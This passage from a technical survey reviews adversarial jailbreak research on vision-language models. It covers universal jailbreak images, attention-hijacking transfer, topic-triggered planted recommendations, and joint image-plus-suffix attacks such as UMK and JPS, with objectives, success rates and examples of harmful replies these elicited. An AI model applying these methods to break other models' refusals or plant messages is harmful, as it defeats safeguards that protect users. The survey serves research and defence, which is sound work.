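An image that produces the same sentence on 1,000 new messages is still target-specific, because the behaviour is fixed throughout the optimisation. An attacker who wants to advertise a different website needs a new image. A universal jailbreak uses one image to make the model give many harmful answers that the attacker never wrote down. The jailbreak that Bailey and colleagues built is close to the border between the two types, since its target behaviour is simply to agree.

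The attacker also has to optimise the image to work across questions. Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured this in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, using OpenFlamingo, an open model from 2023, and the target word "unknown". Images optimised on one prompt forced the word on 22% of test prompts, and images optimised on ten forced it on 62%. Using more than ten prompts added little.

Luo and colleagues got better results by running two opposing searches. One changed the image to make "unknown" more likely, while the other shifted the prompts' vectors to make it less likely. With ten prompts, this raised success to 74%. They think it works because the shifted vectors cover regions that no real wording reaches, so the image has to withstand a wider range of prompts.

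*Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens* (2024) explains the failures differently. An altered picture of a cat still contains a cat, and under a new prompt the model may assign a higher probability to words about the cat than to the target. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that even their best images forced "unknown" on only 34% of caption requests, but not their finding that the same images succeeded on 98% of specific questions about the picture's content.

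Text attacks have the reverse problem. *GhostPrompt* (2026) finds that adversarial text optimised with one image depends on that image. It uses a similar contest between a search for difficult images and a search for better text.

### Why did earlier images fail when the question changed?

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed answer so far in *Attention Hijacking*. They took 100 harmless pairs of images and questions and optimised each image to force one of five replies, ranging from a single word to a full sentence. They then tested each image with its original question, five rewordings and five unrelated questions. They counted only character-for-character matches as successes, which excludes images that merely disrupt the model. The perturbation budget was 16/255. This table gives success rates for plain PGD, VMA and their own method.

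| Model | PGD, same question | PGD, unrelated | VMA, same question | VMA, unrelated | Attention Hijacking, same question | Attention Hijacking, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2% | 23.8% | 98.8% | 8.6% | 98.0% | 67.4% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 92.8% | 3.5% | 94.4% | 0.1% | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 26.8% | 1.6% | 85.6% | 0.3% | 88.0% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 96.4% | 29.6% | 98.0% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 64.5% |

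VMA beats PGD on the original question for every model but does worse on unrelated questions. Its better search seems to fit the image more tightly to the one question it was given. A high success rate on a fixed question therefore doesn't show that an attacker could use the image on real users, who can type anything.

Wang, Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's attention. When a language model generates a token, it gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much that token contributes. In InternVL-2.5, PGD gradually shifted some of this weight from the question to the image, mostly in the middle layers. With a new question, the shift persisted when the image still worked and broke down when it failed.

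Their method makes the shift an explicit aim. It adds a penalty to the usual loss whenever the image's tokens get less than a set multiple of the average weight on the question's tokens. A bound gives the intuition. Let Δ be the target token's lead over its closest rival, in the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Under a local linear approximation, replacing question q with q′ changes this lead by at most

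|Δ(q′) − Δ(q)| ≤ C × A

where A is the total attention weight on the question's tokens and C is a constant. If A is small, a new question can't do much to the lead, and the target stays on top.

The method's advantage comes mainly from the attention penalty rather than from optimising over three wordings of the question. In a test on InternVL-2.5 with one target sentence, the full method succeeded on 99.6% of unrelated questions, and on 96% when it used a single wording. Without the attention penalty, success on unrelated questions fell to 14%, although the image still worked every time on its original question and 91% of the time on rewordings. Extra wordings raised PGD's success on unrelated questions only from 1% to 12%.

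This is better evidence than the correlation alone, because the researchers changed the attention and the result changed with it. But attention can't be the whole explanation. They also tried a penalty that moves all the attention off the question and spreads it evenly over the image. If dominance by the image were enough, this should have worked very well, but it succeeded on only 20% of unrelated questions. How the search shifts the attention evidently matters too. They suggest that their own penalty works better because it switches off once the image dominates, so the search can then work on the words.

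The finding also applies mainly to images optimised on very few questions. Bailey and colleagues used no attention penalty, and their fixed-sentence images worked on nearly all new messages, probably because they optimised on thousands of training messages. Their test was easier, though, because the test messages came from the same collection as the training ones. The newer method needs only one to three examples to make an image work across unrelated questions. Its success rate falls as the target gets longer. In a test with random word sequences, it stayed above 90% on the original question only up to about 60 words.

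### A target that waits for its topic

An image that forces the same reply to every question would soon make a user suspicious. In *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, Schlarmann and Hein (2026) therefore built images that force the chosen reply only when the user raises a certain topic. Most chat systems keep an image in the model's input for the rest of the conversation, so it can still affect a reply many messages later.

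The objective combines a term that makes a normal answer to the first question likely with one that makes the planted message likely once the chosen topic comes up. The length of the conversation between the first question and that topic varied during the optimisation. The planted messages recommended a phone, a non-existent car, a stock or a political party. An attack counted as a success only if the message appeared on the right topic and not before.

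At a budget of 8/255, the attacks had some successes for every message on Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. Some worked after more than 25 unrelated turns, although the optimisation had used at most eight. Rewording the trigger question reduced success only slightly. An older attack with a single prompt and target failed almost completely after the first turn. The newer Qwen3-VL generally resisted better than Qwen2.5-VL. However, a moderate success rate may be enough for an attacker, who can test many images and publish only the ones that work.

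These results complicate the attention explanation, because the user's question determines whether the planted message appears. An image can evidently keep its influence through thousands of words of conversation without making the model ignore what the user asks.

A user who wants a jailbreak needs only a reply that starts by agreeing, not stealth or an exact sentence. Agreement seems to carry over to new questions much more easily than a fixed sentence does. Wang, Liu and colleagues optimised images on single harmful requests and tested them on others. Plain PGD could hardly ever force a fixed sentence across unrelated questions, but at a budget of 16/255 its jailbreak images worked on 46% of the other requests, compared with 4% without an attack. Images made with the attention penalty worked on 94%. GPT-4o-mini judged only whether the model had tried to answer, a standard much easier to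 meet than an exact match.

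## How can one image unlock requests it was never optimised for?

An attacker optimises a universal jailbreak on a small set of examples, and its usefulness depends on how well it works on harmful requests outside that set. Qi and colleagues note that one expert can make such an image, and anyone who finds it online can then use it without knowing how it works.

Researchers use "universal" in more than one sense. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, use it for success across requests, and call success across models transferability. Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, also ask whether a single perturbation works on every picture an attacker adds it to. So far, attackers have found it much easier to make an attack work across many requests than across many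 pictures.

### Sixty-six hateful sentences

Qi and colleagues made their universal image in 2023 by solving

x* = argmin over x in B of Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | x)

This is the general objective given earlier, with the request qᵢ left out. The targets yᵢ are 66 hateful sentences: 21 against a gender, 28 against a race and 17 against humanity as a whole. Qi and colleagues generated them with the original LLaMA, which has no safety training, and selected them by hand. During the optimisation the model has no request to refuse, and none of the targets is an agreement to comply. The attacker adds a harmful instruction only after the image is finished.

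The idea came from prompt tuning, which adapts a language model to a task by optimising the input that precedes the user's text, without changing the model's weights. Doing this with a few examples can have much the same effect as retraining. An adversarial image is also an optimised input, so Qi and colleagues treated the 66 sentences as examples of a jailbroken model's output. They hoped the image would make the model produce other text of the same kind, as well as the sentences themselves.

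They tested this on MiniGPT-4 with 40 harmful instructions in four categories, sampled ten replies to each, and judged the replies by hand. The table shows the share of replies that contained the harmful content.

| Image | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Malice towards humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| ε = 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
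| ε = 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| ε = 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| No limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |

The target sentences resemble the content of the first and last categories. They include no disinformation and no advice on committing crimes, so the two middle columns are the real test of generalisation, and both rose by around 40 percentage points. Even the identity attacks went beyond the targets, with replies that abused Muslims, Jews and disabled people, among others. (The last column is the least reliable, because its percentages suggest that the category had only three instructions.)

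In the first row, MiniGPT-4 saw an ordinary photograph and still produced the requested content for about half of the instructions on disinformation, violence and crime. The headline figure of 87.3% therefore includes many harmful responses that needed no attack.

The margin from the earlier toy model of refusal helps to compare categories that start from such different rates. If every unsuccessful attempt counts as a refusal, the image with no limit lowered the margin by 2.3 for identity attacks, 2.4 for disinformation, 1.7 for violence and crime, and 1.9 for malice towards humanity. These shifts are fairly similar, as one would expect if the image changed a general tendency of the model. But a model that refuses 99.3% of the time would still refuse about 95% of the time after a shift of 2. So we can't tell from this experiment whether the same attack would work on a model with much stronger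 refusals.

Two larger automated tests show a less even effect. In the test of toxic continuations described earlier, the share of toxic outputs rose from 34.8% to 67.2%. The share containing an identity attack rose almost sixfold, from 2.7% to 15.9%, while sexually explicit text rose only from 12.2% to 16.9%. In the other test, Qi and colleagues gave MiniGPT-4 1,000 human-written prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 9.4% of replies with an ordinary image and 24.7% with the image limited to 32/255. Flags for harassment rose from 5.1% to 17.5%, but flags for self-harm rose only from zero to 0.9%. The image generalises, but its effect is strongest on text that resembles its targets.

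### Optimising for agreement

Niu and colleagues kept the request in the objective. Their method, imgJP, looks for the image that maximises

Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | qᵢ, x)

where each qᵢ is a harmful request and aᵢ is an affirmative opening that restates it. They placed no limit on the changes to the image. They optimised it on 25 requests and then tested it on 100 others.

On a version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2, the image succeeded on 88% of the training requests and 92% of the new ones. On MiniGPT-v2, a later model, it succeeded on 92% of each set. With 100 test requests, the gap between 88% and 92% is too small to mean much, but the success rate did not fall on new requests for either model.

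More surprisingly, an image optimised for a single request did worse on that request, succeeding only about 77% of the time. Niu and colleagues infer that harmful requests are closely related, so attacking them together helps with each one. Overfitting could also explain the result. It may also be why Bailey and colleagues' images made a model agree to a request and then stop. An image that has to fit 25 different openings is harder to overfit in this way.

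The success rates should be treated with some caution because Niu and colleagues count any relevant reply as a success, even if it mainly repeats or rephrases the request. They also report no success rate for an ordinary image, so it isn't clear how much of the 92% is due to the attack.

### One perturbation for many pictures

Niu and colleagues also tested whether a single perturbation could turn different pictures into jailbreaks, with a limit on how much it could change each one. They divided requests into eight topics, such as drugs and firearms, and collected related pictures for each. For every topic, they optimised one perturbation on 25 requests and ten pictures, then tested it on five new requests and ten new pictures.

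Success on the new combinations ranged from 0 to 38%. The average over the eight topics was about 12% for MiniGPT-4 and 15% for MiniGPT-v2, compared with 92% for the free image. Poor generalisation was only part of the problem, because the perturbations often failed even on the pictures used to optimise them, with average training success of 33% and 37%.

This setup added two constraints, a limited budget and the need for the perturbation to work with many pictures. The second probably matters more. Qi and colleagues' image was still fairly effective at a budget of 16/255, but they optimised it for one particular photograph. A shared perturbation has to have the same effect even when the rest of the image changes, which also changes the vectors that reach the language model.

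Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, found a similar difficulty with a different method. They first optimised an unconstrained image to make several VLMs produce a chosen phrase in reply to harmless questions. A separate network then converted this image into a faint perturbation that they could add to any photograph. In 6,615 comparisons across four models, the perturbation changed 66.4% of the replies, but only 50 replies (0.8%) contained anything related to the chosen phrase, and two of those contained the phrase itself.

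The average combines sharply different results, since BLIP-2 never changed its reply and the other models almost always did. Liu and Lao didn't test jailbreaks, and their converting network loses some detail of the original image, so a more direct method might do better. Still, their result shows that counting every changed reply as a successful attack would be misleading.

### From image to text

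Niu and colleagues also used an image to find a text jailbreak. If an image's vectors can make the language model comply, words with similar vectors might too. They therefore optimised an image against a VLM built around Llama 2, replaced each of the image's vectors with a word that had a similar vector, and gave the resulting text to Llama 2 without the image.

A single text produced this way worked on 30 to 34% of new requests. When the researchers generated 20 texts and tried them one after another, at least one worked on 93% of requests, compared with 84% for GCG. They conclude that their method is more efficient than GCG, since optimising an image takes little compute.

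The comparison favours their method, however, because GCG had only one text and theirs had 20. Repeated attempts account for most of the improvement. If each text has a 34% chance of working and the chances are independent, at least one of five will work 87% of the time, which is close to the 86% the researchers measured.

Two older text attacks, GBDA and PEZ, scored zero in the same test, so arbitrary strings of words probably wouldn't reach 30 to 34%. Some of the image's effect evidently survives the conversion into real words. This suggests that image and text jailbreaks exploit partly the same weakness in the language model, and that the image is mainly an easier way to reach it. Most of the effect is lost, though, which fits the earlier point that the best vectors usually lie between words.

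### Does continuing hateful text teach an image to break refusals?

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking*, argue that hateful sentences make poor targets. Each term of the loss is computed with the earlier target words already in place, so the image only has to help the model continue a hateful sentence once it has begun, which a language model tends to do anyway. In their view, such an image strengthens this tendency but is not optimised to turn a refusal into an answer.

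They tested the first part of this claim with unaltered images. They began the model's reply with text of varying toxicity and let LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, another open VLM from 2023, continue it. Almost no continuations were harmful after the mildest openings, compared with about 20% after the most toxic ones. This shows that toxic context alone can lead to some harmful output, but an adversarial image could still raise the rate considerably.

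Their alternative pairs harmless text with toxic targets:

L = Σₖ −log p(tₖ | b₁, …, bₖ₋₁, x)

Here b₁, b₂ and so on are the words of a harmless sentence, and tₖ is a toxic word that the image should make the model produce in place of the sentence's next word. Nothing in the text leads towards tₖ, so the image alone has to make the model produce it. Kim and colleagues combined this loss with the older one, on the theory that the new loss gets the model to start writing harmful text and the old one keeps it going.

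They then compared an image optimised with both losses to one optimised only on Qi and colleagues' sentences, both with a budget of 32/255. The first four rows of the table cover collections of harmful requests, few of which contain openly toxic language. RealToxicityPrompts consists of sentence openings that tend to provoke toxic continuations. Each figure is the share of replies that GPT-4o rated as clear violations.

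| Test set | InstructBLIP, ordinary image | InstructBLIP, hateful sentences | InstructBLIP, Benign-to-Toxic | LLaVA-1.5, ordinary image | LLaVA-1.5, hateful sentences | LLaVA-1.5, Benign-to-Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 14.3% | 48.3% | 76.4% | 9.2% | 15.9% | 47.5% |
| HarmBench | 22.2% | 39.3% | 68.3% | 22.3% | 28.3% | 51.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 15.0% | 40.0% | 68.3% | 16.0% | 25.3% | 41.3% |
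| StrongREJECT | 34.7% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 12.0% | 20.8% | 55.0% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 24.0% | 43.6% | 56.4% | 27.9% | 53.4% | 59.2% |

The LLaVA-1.5 results fit the argument well. Using hateful sentences as targets added 25 percentage points on RealToxicityPrompts, where the text is already toxic, but only 6 to 9 points on the harmful requests. The new method added 25 to 43 points on those requests. The InstructBLIP results fit less well, because the hateful sentences added 34 points on AdvBench and 25 on JailbreakBench, more than the 20 they added on RealToxicityPrompts. So the older targets can generalise to politely worded requests, but how well depends heavily on the model.

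It is less clear that the new images work by breaking refusals. Kim and colleagues left the user's message empty when optimising the images, as Qi and colleagues had done, so neither image was trained on a request that the model would refuse. The new loss trains an image to make the model insert toxic words where they don't belong, and the replies show signs of this. On AdvBench, an automated toxicity classifier flagged 1.2% of InstructBLIP's replies with an ordinary image, 4.8% with the hateful-sentence image and 43.5% with the new one. Most AdvBench requests are for things like instructions, which needn't be abusive to be useful, so some of the "successful" replies were probably abuse instead of the help the user had asked for. Kim and colleagues also found that giving the new loss more weight made InstructBLIP's replies more obscene and less fluent.

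Their experiment still supports the narrower conclusion that an image generalises better when the text around it gives less help during optimisation, because that help may be missing later. Luo and colleagues made their images more general in a similar way, by running an opposing search that made the target less likely.

### Were the models just weak?

The simplest explanation of universality is that the early models hardly refused anything, so a small push in any harmful direction was enough. This is plausible for MiniGPT-4, given its behaviour with an ordinary photograph, but it fits less well with a version of LLaVA that Qi and colleagues also attacked. That version was built on Llama-2-Chat, which had much more thorough safety training than MiniGPT-4's language model. LLaVA produced toxic continuations 9.2% of the time with an ordinary image and 52.3% with an adversarial one. Measured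 by the toy model's margin, this is a larger shift than the same test found on MiniGPT-4.

Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) provide a stronger test in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*. They optimised an image on a mixture of harmless and harmful questions, always with the same short phrase of agreement as the target. In a second version, they varied the target at random among many such phrases, none written for a particular question. They also tried starting the model's reply with the agreeing phrase, without any image. The table shows how often an automated judge rated the reply unsafe.

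| Attack | Phi-3.5-Vision | Llama-3.2-Vision | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 18.5% |
| Reply started with the phrase | 40.1% | 14.7% | 16.0% | 45.3% |
| Image, one target phrase | 20.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 43.2% |
| Image, many target phrases | 93.4% | 65.0% | 72.9% | 87.3% |

Three of these models almost never gave unsafe replies without an attack, yet one image per model raised the rate to between 65 and 93%. The image with many phrases raised the rate by the largest margin on Phi-3.5-Vision, which started with the lowest rate, and by the smallest on LLaVA-1.5, which started with the highest. Weak refusals therefore can't explain why one image works on requests it wasn't optimised for, although they do explain why the early papers had such high rates without an attack.

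The first row of the table has no image, and merely adding one can weaken refusals. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that adding a blank image raised the jailbreak rate of LLaVA-1.5 by 28% on one set of harmful requests. The same effect may explain some of the rise in the table, but it is unlikely to account for a jump from 1.9% to 93.4%. The four models are also fairly small, with at most 11 billion parameters, so we can infer little from them about the largest current models.

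An image optimised for a single target phrase can succeed by producing that phrase and nothing else. Varying the phrase removes this option, because the targets then have only agreement in common. This helps explain the gap between using one phrase and using many. Cui and colleagues go further, arguing that exact wording makes an image brittle because many different replies would serve the attacker equally well. Their loss therefore rewards replies that are close in meaning to the target.

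### Harmful text or compliance?

If weak models don't explain this, the image must change the model's behaviour in some general way. It could make harmful text more likely whatever the user asks for, or make the model more willing to follow instructions. Either change would produce more harmful replies to harmful requests.

Rahmatullaev and colleagues' results favour the compliance explanation. Their target phrases contain nothing harmful, and two-thirds of the questions used in the optimisation were harmless, so the harm came from the user's request once the model had agreed to it. The images also did more than force the first few words of the reply. On Llama-3.2-Vision and Qwen2-VL, the image optimised for one target phrase was about three times as effective as starting the reply with that phrase. On Phi-3.5-Vision, however, the phrase alone did better than the image.

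Wei and colleagues looked for the change inside three VLMs. They recorded each model's internal values just before it replied to harmless requests, harmful requests that it refused and harmful requests that it answered. The three groups were clearly separate in the middle and later layers. The answered harmful requests would probably have looked like harmless ones if the jailbroken model had failed to notice the harm. Many of the harmful answers also included a warning about safety or the law. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the harm but fails to refuse.

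They then took the direction from the average refused request to the average answered one, and measured how far adding an image moved a request along it. The answered requests moved further than the refused ones, and harmless requests barely moved. This pattern follows partly from how they defined the direction, but they estimated the direction on one dataset and found the same pattern on another and under several other attacks. Removing the movement along this direction made the models safer, which suggests that the movement helps cause the jailbreaks. However, only one of the attacks used gradients, and it wasn't one of the universal images discussed here.

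Greater compliance only partly explains the effect of Qi and colleagues' image, which was optimised on hateful sentences that contain no agreement. Identity attacks rose far more than most other kinds of toxic text in the model's continuations, as one would expect if the image shifted the model towards the content of its targets. Their comparison with text suggests that the two effects can occur separately. The image made the model both more hateful and more compliant in general. Adversarial text optimised on the same 66 sentences made it only more hateful, raising identity attacks from 26.2% to 58.5% but roughly halving success on violence and crime.

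The balance between the two effects therefore seems to depend on the targets. Agreeing phrases mostly produce compliance, and the user's request supplies the harmful content. Hateful sentences and toxic words also push the model towards abuse, which can raise a toxicity score without giving the user what they asked for, so agreeing phrases are probably the better target for an attacker who wants answers.

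## What is gained by optimising an image and a text together?

An attacker can optimise a jailbreak image to produce hateful text or to make the model begin its reply by agreeing, and each choice typically fails in a different way. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) give an example of each from MiniGPT-4 in *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models*. With an image optimised on Qi and colleagues' hateful sentences, the model answered a request for a computer virus with a tirade describing humans as carriers of a deadly virus and calling for them to be banned from the internet. The reply was harmful but didn't provide what the user had asked for. With an image optimised for affirmative openings, the model agreed to write a message encouraging suicide, but then told the reader that people cared about them and that help was available.

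The Universal Master Key (UMK) is meant to avoid both failures. It consists of an adversarial image and a short adversarial suffix, which the attacker adds to any harmful request.

### The two stages

The first stage repeats Qi and colleagues' search for an image that makes 66 hateful sentences likely, starting from random noise. The second stage starts from that image, adds a suffix and solves

(x*, s*) = argmin over x and s of Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | x, qᵢ + s)

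Here x is the image, qᵢ + s is a harmful request followed by the suffix, and aᵢ is an affirmative opening that restates the request. The sum runs over 66 requests from AdvBench.

The hateful sentences are meant to make harmful content more likely, and the affirmative openings are meant to tie that content to the request. But the second formula doesn't include the hateful sentences, so they affect the result only through the image that the second search starts from, and that search may undo some of their effect.

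The language model receives the image and the text as vectors in a single sequence, so one backward pass gives the sensitivity of the loss to every pixel value and every suffix token. PGD then updates the image, and GCG updates the suffix. Updating the suffix takes more compute because GCG also has to run the model on each candidate swap.

### What happened on MiniGPT-4

Wang, Ji and colleagues tested UMK on 100 AdvBench requests that they hadn't used in the optimisation. They judged the replies by hand and counted a reply as a success only if it was harmful, relevant and useful.

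| Attack | Requests used in the optimisation | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37% |
| Text suffix only (GCG) | 68.2% | 50% |
| Image, hateful sentences | – | 64% |
| Image, affirmative openings | 89.4% | 83% |
| UMK | 100% | 96% |

The text attack did fairly poorly even on the requests it was optimised for, so its 50% may understate what text can do alone.

Two further versions of the attack show what each part adds. The table gives success rates on the same 100 new requests.

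| Targets | Image only | Image and suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative openings | 83% | 92% |
| Hateful sentences, then affirmative openings | 89% | 96% |

With neither the suffix nor the hateful sentences, the attack fails on 17 requests. Starting the image from the hateful sentences cuts this to 11, adding the suffix instead cuts it to 8, and doing both cuts it to 4. Both parts seem to help, the suffix more so, but some of these differences are only four or six requests and could easily be chance. Only the full improvement in success rate, from 83% to 96%, is fairly convincing.

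It is also unclear why the hateful sentences help. Wang, Ji and colleagues say that stage gives the image a toxic meaning. They tested UMK's image without its suffix on prompts that tend to provoke toxic continuations. An automated classifier found some kind of toxicity in 77.0% of the outputs, compared with 67.2% for the image optimised only on hateful sentences. But only 7.3% contained an identity attack, compared with 18.1% for the hateful-sentence image and 6.4% for the image aimed only at affirmative openings. If the hateful meaning had survived the second stage, UMK's image should have produced many more identity attacks than an image that never had it. The first stage may instead help by providing a better starting point for the second.

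### Where the pair did worse

Wang, Ji and colleagues also tested UMK on Qi and colleagues' 40 harmful instructions, with five replies to each. UMK beat the hateful-sentence image by 6 to 13 percentage points in three of the four categories. In the fourth, malice towards humanity, UMK succeeded 46.7% of the time and the hateful-sentence image 60.0%. They say this is because most instructions in this category are questions, whereas the requests used to optimise UMK were commands.

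That may be right, but the gap is so small that it hardly needs explaining. The percentages are consistent with a category of three instructions and fifteen replies, in which case UMK succeeded seven times and the older image nine times. The explanation gets more support from the image optimised only to produce affirmative openings, which succeeded 6.7% of the time in this category, compared with 33.3% with no attack.

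Another experiment replaced the suffix with a second adversarial image. Two images did worse than UMK in every category, even though an image takes up 32 tokens in MiniGPT-4 and the suffix only 20, and pixels are easier to optimise. On disinformation, the success rate was 68.9%, compared with 95.6% for UMK. With two images, the model often agreed twice, or agreed and then stopped.

Wang, Ji and colleagues suggest that two images pushing for agreement outweigh the request. They also note that VLMs usually learn from single images paired with text, so two images are unfamiliar input. If the second explanation is right, the experiment is a poor test of whether text adds something that images can't. Still, except on identity attacks, two images did only slightly better than one image aimed at affirmative openings, so a shortage of image tokens probably didn't limit the image attack.

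The main limitation Wang, Ji and colleagues acknowledge is that UMK transfers poorly to other models. VLMs differ in architecture, weights and how they split text into tokens, and UMK looks close to gibberish, so the researchers think its meaning changes greatly from one model to the next. Cui and colleagues later confirmed that it transfers poorly.

The UMK method works on a newer model if the attacker has that model's weights. When Cui and colleagues optimised UMK on Qwen2-VL, it succeeded on 97.8%, 70.0% and 54.8% of requests in three test collections. Qi and colleagues' image succeeded on 1.0%, 0.4% and 5.4%, no better than sending the requests without an attack. On the second collection, UMK's replies averaged 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing they were. Even if every failure scored zero, the successful replies would have averaged only about 0.5.

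### Is it enough to use both?

UMK might do well because it uses two channels, or because the search fits the image and the suffix to each other. Telling these apart requires comparing a jointly optimised pair with an image and a suffix that were optimised separately and then combined. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in *JailBound*, with a different kind of objective. They trained a simple classifier to separate safe from unsafe requests using the VLM's internal activations, then changed the image and suffix to move a request across the classifier's boundary. They optimise a new pair for each request, so the method isn't universal.

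| Attack | Llama-3.2-Vision | Qwen2.5-VL | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 30.7% | 57.7% |
| Text only | 80.4% | 66.2% | 82.1% |
| Image only | 82.0% | 54.8% | 74.0% |
| Both, made separately | 88.3% | 80.4% | 91.4% |
| Both, made together | 94.4% | 91.4% | 97.2% |

A simple calculation shows how to read these figures. On Qwen2.5-VL, 69.3% of requests fail with no attack. The text reduces failures to 49% of that level, and the image reduces them to 65%. If the two effects are independent, using both should leave

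69.3% × 0.49 × 0.65 ≈ 22%

of requests failing, a success rate of 78%. The measured rate for separately made parts was 80.4%. The same calculation predicts 87% for Llama-3.2-Vision and 89% for MiniGPT-4, and the measured rates were 88.3% and 91.4%. So the separate parts behave almost as if they were independent, and optimising them together then removes at least half of the remaining failures.

For UMK, the calculation predicts a success rate of 87% from the text attack and the image optimised to elicit affirmative openings. The jointly optimised version with the same targets reached 92%. The difference is in the same direction, but five requests in 100 is weak evidence.

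The high rates without an attack are partly due to the benchmark, which includes requests for legal, financial and health advice that a model may reasonably answer. Song and colleagues also trained their classifier on this benchmark. But optimising the image and text together still helped on requests that the model usually refuses. On requests about illegal activity, Qwen2.5-VL complied 2.9% of the time with no attack, 64.7% when the image and text were optimised separately and 82.4% when they were optimised together.

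How much a second channel adds depends on how well the first already works. In *Align is not Enough*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) alternately optimised a universal image and suffix. With GPT-4 as the judge, the pair succeeded on 80% of new requests on LLaVA-1.5 and 85% on MiniGPT-v2. GCG's suffix alone reached 75% and 77%, while Qi and colleagues' image alone reached 46% and 66%. The pair therefore beat GCG's suffix by only 5 to 8 percentage points, although its own suffix was half as long. Wang, Ji and colleagues ran the same two single-channel attacks on MiniGPT-4, where the image did better than the suffix.

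### Does the search have to be simultaneous?

Optimising the parts one after the other may be nearly as good as optimising them together, if the later part takes account of the earlier one. The clearest evidence comes from models that take speech instead of images. *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models* (Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow, 2026) combined GCG for text with PGD for audio. The joint attack succeeded 1.5 to 20 times as often as attacks on text or audio alone.

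Krishnan and colleagues then tried a faster version that optimises the suffix without audio, fixes it, and then optimises the audio with the suffix in place. Its success rate was about 10 points lower on average than the joint search's, but the gap shrank as the suffix got longer, and the faster version sometimes did better. It took a sixth to a quarter of the computing time. They also noticed that the joint search mostly improves the suffix early on and the audio later, so it was already working roughly in sequence. When the joint search does worse, they suspect that changes to the suffix and the audio are working against each other.

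In *JPS*, Chen, Cui and colleagues (2025) found that adding a text to an optimised image and refitting the image to that text raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 80.5% to 92.5% on InternVL2, from 81.0% to 92.0% on Qwen2-VL and from 84.0% to 96.0% on MiniGPT-4. Four more rounds of refitting changed these figures by at most 2.5 points.

Defenders can use joint optimisation too, by training a model against the images and suffixes it produces. *E²AT* (2025) reports that this protects the model better than training against images or suffixes alone.

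### Should the image and the text have different jobs?

In UMK's second stage, the image and suffix are both optimised to make the model agree to the request. Chen and colleagues argue that forcing a fixed opening can distract the model from the rest of the request. In their method, JPS, the image is meant to overcome refusals and the text to make the answer useful. The text is a readable instruction that a group of language-model agents revises based on the model's replies, so JPS needs gradients only for the image.

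They measured how often a reply counted as harmful and how often it fulfilled the attacker's purpose. The table shows both rates on HarmBench, in that order. (Chen and colleagues define the second rate in two ways, but their figures only make sense as shares of all requests.)

| Version | InternVL2 | Qwen2-VL | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMK | 44.5% / 37.5% | 48.5% / 40.0% | 85.0% / 74.0% |
| JPS | 93.5% / 86.5% | 89.5% / 76.5% | 98.0% / 83.0% |
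| JPS without the text | 80.5% / 74.0% | 81.0% / 74.5% | 84.0% / 75.5% |
| JPS without the adversarial image | 18.5% / 14.5% | 42.5% / 36.5% | 96.5% / 83.5% |

JPS is clearly the stronger attack on the two newer models, but its text seems to help mostly by getting more requests past the refusals, which the image was meant to do. If the text mainly improved the quality of answers, as intended, removing it should lower the second rate more than the first. Instead, the first rate fell by at least as much on all three models.

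When a language model rewrites a request, it can lose the attacker's original purpose, as happened with an earlier method. In *Jailbreak Vision Language Models via Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt*, Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) optimised one image to elicit agreement, without pairing it with any request, then had a language model rewrite each request until the attack worked. In Chen and colleagues' tests on HarmBench, this method produced harmful replies to 55 to 61% of requests but fulfilled the attacker's purpose for only 37 to 39%. In one of their examples, a request for help spreading hateful conspiracy theories became an explanation of why such theories spread, with suggestions for limiting the harm.

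The last row of the table also affects how far UMK's original results can be generalised. Without the adversarial image, JPS almost stopped working on InternVL2 but worked almost as well as before on MiniGPT-4, where a well-written instruction was enough. This makes MiniGPT-4 a poor model for measuring what an image adds to a text, and it is the only model on which Wang, Ji and colleagues tested UMK's separate parts. On recent commercial models, both the image and the text seem to matter. In *Mosaic*, Lan, Shen and colleagues (2026) attacked GPT-4o with images optimised on open models and requests whose words they had shuffled, and succeeded 69.7% of the time. Success fell to 54.9% without the shuffling and 44.8% without the adversarial image.

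## What do hybrid attacks add to an optimised image?

A hybrid attack combines an optimised image with material made without gradients, such as a readable instruction, printed words or a generated picture. The best-known example is HADES, from *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* (2024). Li, Guo and colleagues designed it after measuring how ordinary images affect refusals.

### What an ordinary image does

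Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 750 harmful instructions, 150 in each of five categories: violence, financial crime, privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse. They gave each instruction to six VLMs on its own, with a blank image, and with a harmful picture from the web matching its subject. They also tested the language model underlying each VLM. The table shows how often an automated judge rated the reply harmful.

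| Model | Underlying language model | VLM, text only | VLM, blank image | VLM, harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
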